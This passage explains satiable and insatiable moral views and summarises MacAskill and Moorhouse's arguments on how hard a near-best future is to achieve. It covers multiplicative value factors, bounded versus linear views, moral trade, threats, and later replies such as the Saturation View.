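These dangers give a satiable agent a reason to keep growing after it has enough for its purpose, just as Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check its work. Suppose an agent with a ten-thousandth of all resources has a 50 per cent chance of surviving its rivals' attacks, and one with a hundredth has a 90 per cent chance. If the agent survives, growing a hundredfold raises its satisfaction only from 99 to 99.99 per cent. But because growth makes survival more likely, its expected satisfaction rises from about 50 to 90 per cent.

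While the contest is dangerous, satiable and insatiable agents both have reason to copy the fastest-growing rival, so the insatiable ones need not overtake the others. The two will behave differently only once they feel secure. But rivals may not be able to tell which agents would be content with a small share. An agent that keeps arming itself for defence looks much like one that wants everything, and its neighbours may arm in response. A satiable agent would value secure property more than further territory, and should be willing to give up most of its claims to get it.

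### Which moral views are satiable

Bargains like these could give nearly everyone a future close to the best they could imagine if most people's moral views were satiable, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think few plausible views are. They argue this in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series from the research group Forethought, and summarise the argument in *How hard to achieve is eutopia*. By "eutopia" they mean a future close to the best achievable.

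MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by comparing gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first and a 50 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years is as good as a guarantee of the second. Most people would prefer a guaranteed future of freedom and plenty to a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. If that preference is right, the guaranteed future has more than a tenth of the value of the best possible one. MacAskill and Moorhouse share the intuition but conclude that it is wrong.

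One of their reasons is that a civilisation could get almost everything right and still lose most of the value through a single error, such as misjudging how many people there should be or how to treat digital minds. They suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a civilisation achieves 80 per cent on each, it ends up with only 11 per cent of the possible value. This result depends on multiplying the factors, since adding them would give 80 per cent.

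The other argument is about resources. On an unbounded view, there is no upper limit to how good a future could be. The most plausible unbounded views are roughly linear, such as the view that only total happiness matters. To come close to the best future on such a view, a civilisation must use almost all the galaxies it can reach, and use them in a very specific way. If one kind of mind produces far more happiness per unit of energy than any other, a universe full of slightly different minds may achieve only a small fraction of the happiness that was possible.

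A bounded view, which puts an upper limit on value, may not be satiable in practice. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and distant civilisations have already created 1,000 times as much good as humanity could ever add. Humanity's contribution then covers such a short stretch of the curve relating value to the amount of good that the curve is nearly straight there. The first half of the contribution is worth barely more than the second half, so the view is almost linear in what humanity adds. A view that sets a low limit on the difference humanity makes would avoid this, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think such views have serious problems of their own.

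Even when a satiable view is easy to satisfy, a small amount of bad can ruin the future by its standards, depending on how it combines good and bad things. Suppose someone applies the satiable formula above to good and bad things separately, then subtracts the bad from the good. If a civilisation devotes one millionth of its resources to things this person considers terrible and the rest to good things, the future has half its maximum value. If it devotes a ten-thousandth to terrible things, only 1 per cent is left. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own models, one part in 10²² is enough to prevent a mostly great future. If the person instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, devoting a ten-thousandth to terrible things makes almost no difference.

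### What trade can achieve

People with different moral views can all benefit from trade if they want different resources. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, most people want a pleasant human civilisation, and a minority want the greatest total happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants, even if one started with far less power. Groups can also trade if they differ in which places they prefer, how patient they are, or how they feel about risk.

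Trade is harder between agents with linear values who want the same resources, but they can still gain if some use of those resources serves both. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group controls half of all resources, and each considers the shared project 80 per cent as good as its own ideal project. Pooling everything then gives each group 80 per cent of what it could achieve with all the resources, compared with 50 per cent if they work separately. If the shared project is only 40 per cent as good, they do better working separately. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect good compromises to be rare, because the best use of resources on each view is likely to be very specific.

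Similar values can even make trade less rewarding. Two groups that care most about worship, but of different gods, may find no activity that satisfies both. Either group could more easily bargain with environmentalists.

If the correct moral view is linear, its supporters will therefore get roughly what their initial share allows. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a rough guess that if one person in 1,000 holds altruistic values at the time of bargaining, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people with roughly linear preferences. Great wealth and long reflection might also give many other people linear preferences, which would leave the altruists with more competitors for the same galaxies.

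Threats could undo much of the benefit of trade. Suppose groups carry out threats using 1 per cent of all resources, and someone with linear values approves of how the other 99 per cent is used. If good and bad count equally, the result is worth 98 per cent of the maximum. If the worst things are 100 times as bad as the best things are good, the result is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think preventing such threats is worth a considerable sacrifice, though they have not studied the problem closely and are unsure whether any legal system could reliably prevent them. If threats can be prevented, they expect trade to bring about a mostly great future on bounded views but not, in general, on linear ones.

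Trade also requires that somebody with the right values has bargaining power and that others permit the exchange. A dictator has nobody to trade with, and a majority may ban something it has little use for but a minority values greatly. Timing also matters because many people today would be content with a long, comfortable life and might give up claims to distant galaxies to get it. Once they are rich enough to have that life anyway, only more galaxies can satisfy them further, so they no longer have a reason to make that trade.

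MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Replies to the *Better Futures* essays

MacAskill has since worked with Christian Tarsney on a moral view in which the amount of possible good is limited, and he presents it in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). As he restates it in *The Saturation view some responses*, the value of a life depends partly on how many similar lives already exist. Each near-duplicate adds less than the one before, and their combined value approaches a limit. Someone who accepts this view would gain little by filling a second galaxy with copies of the people in the first.

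A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why value should have a ceiling, since logarithmic utility also gives diminishing returns without one. The choice greatly affects how much an agent will accept in a bargain. In the table above, the agent with a ceiling settles for 0.1 per cent of all resources and the agent with logarithmic utility for 8 per cent. Even an agent with a ceiling may need a large share of resources if there are vastly many kinds of good life, since it would want to create some of each.

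In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, another reader questioned whether people should aim for a near-best future that they will probably miss. The reader compared society to a ship and argued for improving it so that it reliably moves towards better waters, even if it never reaches the best island. Moorhouse replied that the two approaches will often lead to the same actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining all the power. He agreed that a gamble with a slim chance of a great future might be wrong even if it had the highest expected value.

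Moorhouse also warned against reading too much into small percentages. A future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could still be far better than the present, with real joy and freedom. An agent with satiable values might be almost completely satisfied with such a future, while one with linear values would regard nearly all possible value as lost.
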